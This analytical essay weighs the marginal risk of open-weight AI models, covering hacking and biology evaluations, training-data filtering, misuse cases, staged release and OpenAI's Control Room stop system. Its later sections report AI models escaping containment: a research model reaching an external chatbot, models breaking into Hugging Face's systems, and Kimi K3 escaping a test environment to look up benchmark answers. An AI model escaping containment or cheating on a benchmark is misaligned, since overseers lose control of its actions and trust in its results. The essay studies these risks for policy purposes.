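A model may be able to help criminals without adding much to what they can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. If criminals succeed in 30 attacks a year without a model and would succeed in 40 with it, the marginal risk is 10 attacks. Their framework has six steps:

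1. Define the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, given closed models, search engines and other tools.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk after those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies and found that most lacked enough evidence to estimate marginal risk. They judged that risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. AI has since become far better at hacking, so the judgement about software flaws needs revisiting.

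### A cyber case: GLM-5.3

Suppose someone with modest skills downloads GLM-5.3 and uses it to break into company networks. The model has 753 billion weights, which take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Few individuals own such a server, but a criminal group could afford to rent one.

Attackers already had other open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives scores from Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks:

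| Model | Weights | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government testers got almost the same results for the two weakest models. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed every step in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

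GLM-5.3 therefore raised the best freely available score by 22 points, but it did not surpass the best closed models. The comparison with Kimi K3 matters more for attackers whom closed providers would block. Tests of longer attacks also suggest that GLM-5.3 advanced what open models could do. The Straits Times reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

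These results do not show how well GLM-5.3 would do against an alert defender. The simulated network has no staff or software watching for intruders, and its designers deliberately included a route for an attack. The added risk is probably greatest for small organisations with weak defences and much lower for a well-guarded bank. Organisations can reduce this risk by installing security updates, and they can use GLM-5.3 to find their own flaws, but many lack the staff to do either quickly.

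The framework can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Once GLM-5.3 was available, a slightly stronger open model would have added little risk by comparison. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 10 per cent, each would look minor, but together they would multiply successful attacks by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each new model with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

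### A biological case: gpt-oss

A person with little training might use a model to make a dangerous virus. Textbooks and the internet already contain much of the relevant science, so it matters whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted related laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. Of those with a language model, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

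The difference could easily be due to chance, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers combined the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

This trial measured how much risk AI adds beyond that of internet access. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI examined the added risk of an open model when closed ones are already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. These versions were weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below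 its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with existing open models, they might have been slightly better at biology, but they did not substantially advance the frontier.

This is much better evidence than a test of whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But it does not cover methods that attackers might discover later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if someone finds one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) also criticises the standard as a "moving target" because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whatever else was available. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI alone decided whether the risk was acceptable. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

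The evidence of added risk is weaker in biology than in hacking, but one successful biological attack could do far more damage. An attacker would also face physical obstacles. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make an attack harder whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

### Removing dangerous material before training

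Developers can try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computing power and did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

The protection from filtering withstood further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and was more than ten times as durable as existing safeguards that developers add after training. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore makes a model less useful as an expert, but does not stop it from helping someone understand material they have already found. The experiment also used models much smaller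 than the leading ones, and the leading models may be better at working out missing facts from the remaining data.

Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro applied a similar approach to hacking. It covered both the training text and the environments in which the model practised tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

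| Model | Tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A hacker would fail about twice as often with the released model as with the unfiltered one, but would still succeed far more often than with Kimi K3.

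Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that the released model remains behind the best closed ones. On this test, the released model was also behind DeepSeek's, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. But K3.1 Pro clearly beat GLM-5.3 on two other hacking tests, so it may still have increased what attackers can do with open models.

Filtering probably works better for biology because much of the danger lies in specialised facts, whereas hacking relies more on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. Z.ai's experience fits this explanation. The company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not intended the model to become more than twice as good at exploiting them. Moonshot's figures also don't show whether further training could restore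 the lost ability.

### What misuse records reveal

Many recorded cases of misuse involve closed models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic discovered both operations by monitoring its own service and banned the accounts.

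Investigators usually learn about misuse of open models by finding the results. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software in emails to government officials. The software got its instructions from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which it reached through Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have blocked those requests, but not if the attackers had run the model themselves.

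A simple count of published cases would therefore be misleading. Suppose providers detect half of all serious misuse of closed models, while investigators trace one case in 20 for open models. If 40 closed-model cases and 5 open-model cases were recorded, the actual totals would be 80 and 100. Nobody knows the detection rates, so the published cases cannot show which type of model criminals misuse more.

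Child sexual abuse imagery provides stronger evidence of harm from open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, has reported that offenders favour openly available image generators, which they can adapt and use in private. A provider cannot ban someone who works entirely on a home computer. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, though some may not have come from open models.

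A central provider may also fail to use its powers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, xAI's closed model, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the image feature after an international outcry, though it could have done so earlier. The restrictions could apply to every user of the service.

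Özcan and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models with their safeguards removed. This shows that people often remove safeguards, but not how much harm follows. Researchers and writers also use such models when ordinary safeguards block legitimate work.

### Whether defenders should get models first

A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and the open model GLM-5.3 followed in August, so the defenders had a head start of about four months over people who had to rely on open models.

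Z.ai allowed much less time, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks of testing could reveal serious problems, but most organisations would need longer to repair their systems.

This example shows why the length of the defenders' head start matters. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws. Selected defenders fix 20 a month while only they have the model, and the rate rises to 40 a month once everyone has it. One flaw that attackers can exploit for one month counts as one flaw-month.

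| Head start | Flaws left at general release | Exposure to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 125 flaw-months |
| Two weeks | 90 | 101 flaw-months |
| Four months | 20 | 5 flaw-months |

The four-month head start is much safer, even though wider access would double the rate of repair. But the example assumes that the selected defenders examine all the affected software and that everyone installs the repairs. If the defenders examined only half the software, 50 flaws would remain at general release and the exposure would rise to 31 flaw-months.

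Supporters of open weights therefore have a good point that restricted access leaves some organisations out. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. A small hospital or a foreign government may not qualify for a company's list of trusted partners, and may have private code that it cannot send to an outside service. AISI adds that some safety research requires direct access to the weights.

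Staged release works best when a provider gives defenders access quickly and the closed model stays ahead long enough for them to finish repairs. AISI found that open models' lag behind closed models in hacking had narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The useful head start may therefore be getting shorter.

### Detecting and stopping decentralised systems

Governments can supervise large AI projects partly because large data centres are easy to find. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that many rules assume that dangerous models need large amounts of computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

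Covenant-72B used about one-twentieth of that amount. More efficient methods could make the threshold less useful by letting developers reach the same ability with less compute. At the rate Kembery cites, a doubling of efficiency every 8.4 months, the compute needed for a given ability would fall twentyfold in about three years, or roughly two to five years given the uncertainty in that rate. Covenant-72B did not benefit from anything like this improvement, since it only matched a model from 2023.

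Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could also avoid thresholds by dividing a large run among several cloud providers, so each sees only a small job. Methods that need little communication between sites make this easier. Cloud providers could respond by checking customers' identities and sharing information about suspicious patterns, but Kryś and colleagues found that work on such checks was progressing too slowly. Both a single company and a volunteer network could use this tactic, so the problem comes from distributed computing as much as from decentralised control.

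A government may detect a system and still be unable to stop it. Running a powerful open model for millions of users still requires specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres, so a government can order the owners of those data centres to stop running it. It would find it much harder to stop one attacker with a private server. In a true peer-to-peer network, where members coordinate directly and replace any computer that leaves, there might be nobody to give the order to.

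No large project has yet reached that point, since the runs that produced Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B both relied on central services. A network without such services would be more resilient to company failures and political pressure, but its members would find it harder to stop a dangerous run.

Kryś and colleagues recommend applying the marginal-risk framework to decentralised AI and take no position on whether it is good or bad overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences are good enough. The 2026 training runs easily meet the first condition. Open-weight models from well-funded companies are much closer to the frontier, so they are the more urgent concern.

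### OpenAI's central stop system

Even a company that owns all its computers may be unable to stop a model quickly. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached an external chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on its internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down about two and a half hours later.

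In November, OpenAI announced a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, as it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job receives an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
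3. If a monitor flags a problem and decides to stop the job, Control Room records the job as terminated.
4. The software then refuses all further requests from that job.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. The job does not have to cooperate, which matters if a model is trying to avoid being stopped.

The 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives an instruction, whereas the two and a half hours in September included confusion about whether to act. A faster switch would not have helped much while staff were unsure. It would also not help with behaviour that the monitors miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further precautions, including training without live internet access and teams of models that continually try to break out of their containment. OpenAI introduced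 many of these after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. This is sensible for safety, but one fault could halt every research job that depends on it. OpenAI uses the system for research and has separate ways to withdraw models from the public. A hospital using a public service with the same design would lose access whenever the stop system failed.

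Open weights make each operator responsible for containment. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Whoever runs a copy can shut it down, and a careful operator might do so faster than a large company. But Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, cannot make thousands of other operators install a stop system or act on a warning.

### The dispute over release rules

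On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations published a letter in favour of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control the weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They also point out that closed models can be stolen, that outsiders may be unable to detect faults in them, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

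The suspension of Fable 5 supports their concern about single points of failure. Their comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When volunteers fix a flaw in an ordinary program, its users have a reason to install the new version, but a criminal who values a model's ability to write attacks has no reason to switch to a safer one.

Many signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Meta and Mistral publish models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both sell access to closed models. Anthropic, which relies on closed models, did not sign. These interests are a reason to give more weight to tests by government institutes than to companies' general statements about safety, though they do not make either side wrong.

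OpenAI's position also has limits. Less than four weeks after the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills close to the best would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The two views are compatible if one opposes a general ban but wants to restrict the most dangerous models. The letter gives little guidance on which models to restrict.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers based on the danger that tests reveal. Developers could publish low-risk models freely, but would have to provide stronger evidence of safety before releasing more capable ones. In their Transformer article, they suggest that only verified users might receive the weights of some future models, and only for approved purposes. The options differ in what a developer can still do after release:

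| Form of release | Example | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Service for selected users | Mythos 5 | The provider can monitor, ban, patch and withdraw |
| Service for the public | Fable 5 | The same, but with many more users to monitor |
| Weights for approved users | LLaMA in 2023 | The developer chooses the first recipients, but copies can leak |
| Weights for everyone after a delay | GLM-5.3 | None over copies, but the developer can fix problems beforehand |
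| Weights for everyone after filtering | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None over copies, but the model may be less dangerous |

Sharing weights only with approved users is the weakest compromise. It excludes many legitimate users, and a single leak can permanently remove the protection, as happened with LLaMA within a week. Approved users could instead work with the weights on secure computers that prevent copying. This would allow much of the research that needs direct access, but a hospital using the model this way could still have it withdrawn.

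The two sides also disagree about how much evidence a restriction requires. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Waiting is reasonable for models that add little to existing risks, since restrictions would certainly burden users. Waiting is much harder to defend for a model that could contribute to mass deaths, because nobody could recall copies of the model after the first attack.

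A tiered system also needs someone to set the thresholds. If each developer decides for itself, the least cautious one determines what everyone can download. If one government decides, it could use safety rules to protect its own companies or cut off foreign users. Several independent testing institutes could share the assessment, with published criteria and a right of appeal, but developers in countries that don't take part could still release whatever their governments allow. China's cooperation would be particularly important because its companies publish most of the strongest open models. The Indian Express reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities, so Beijing may accept some limits for its own security.
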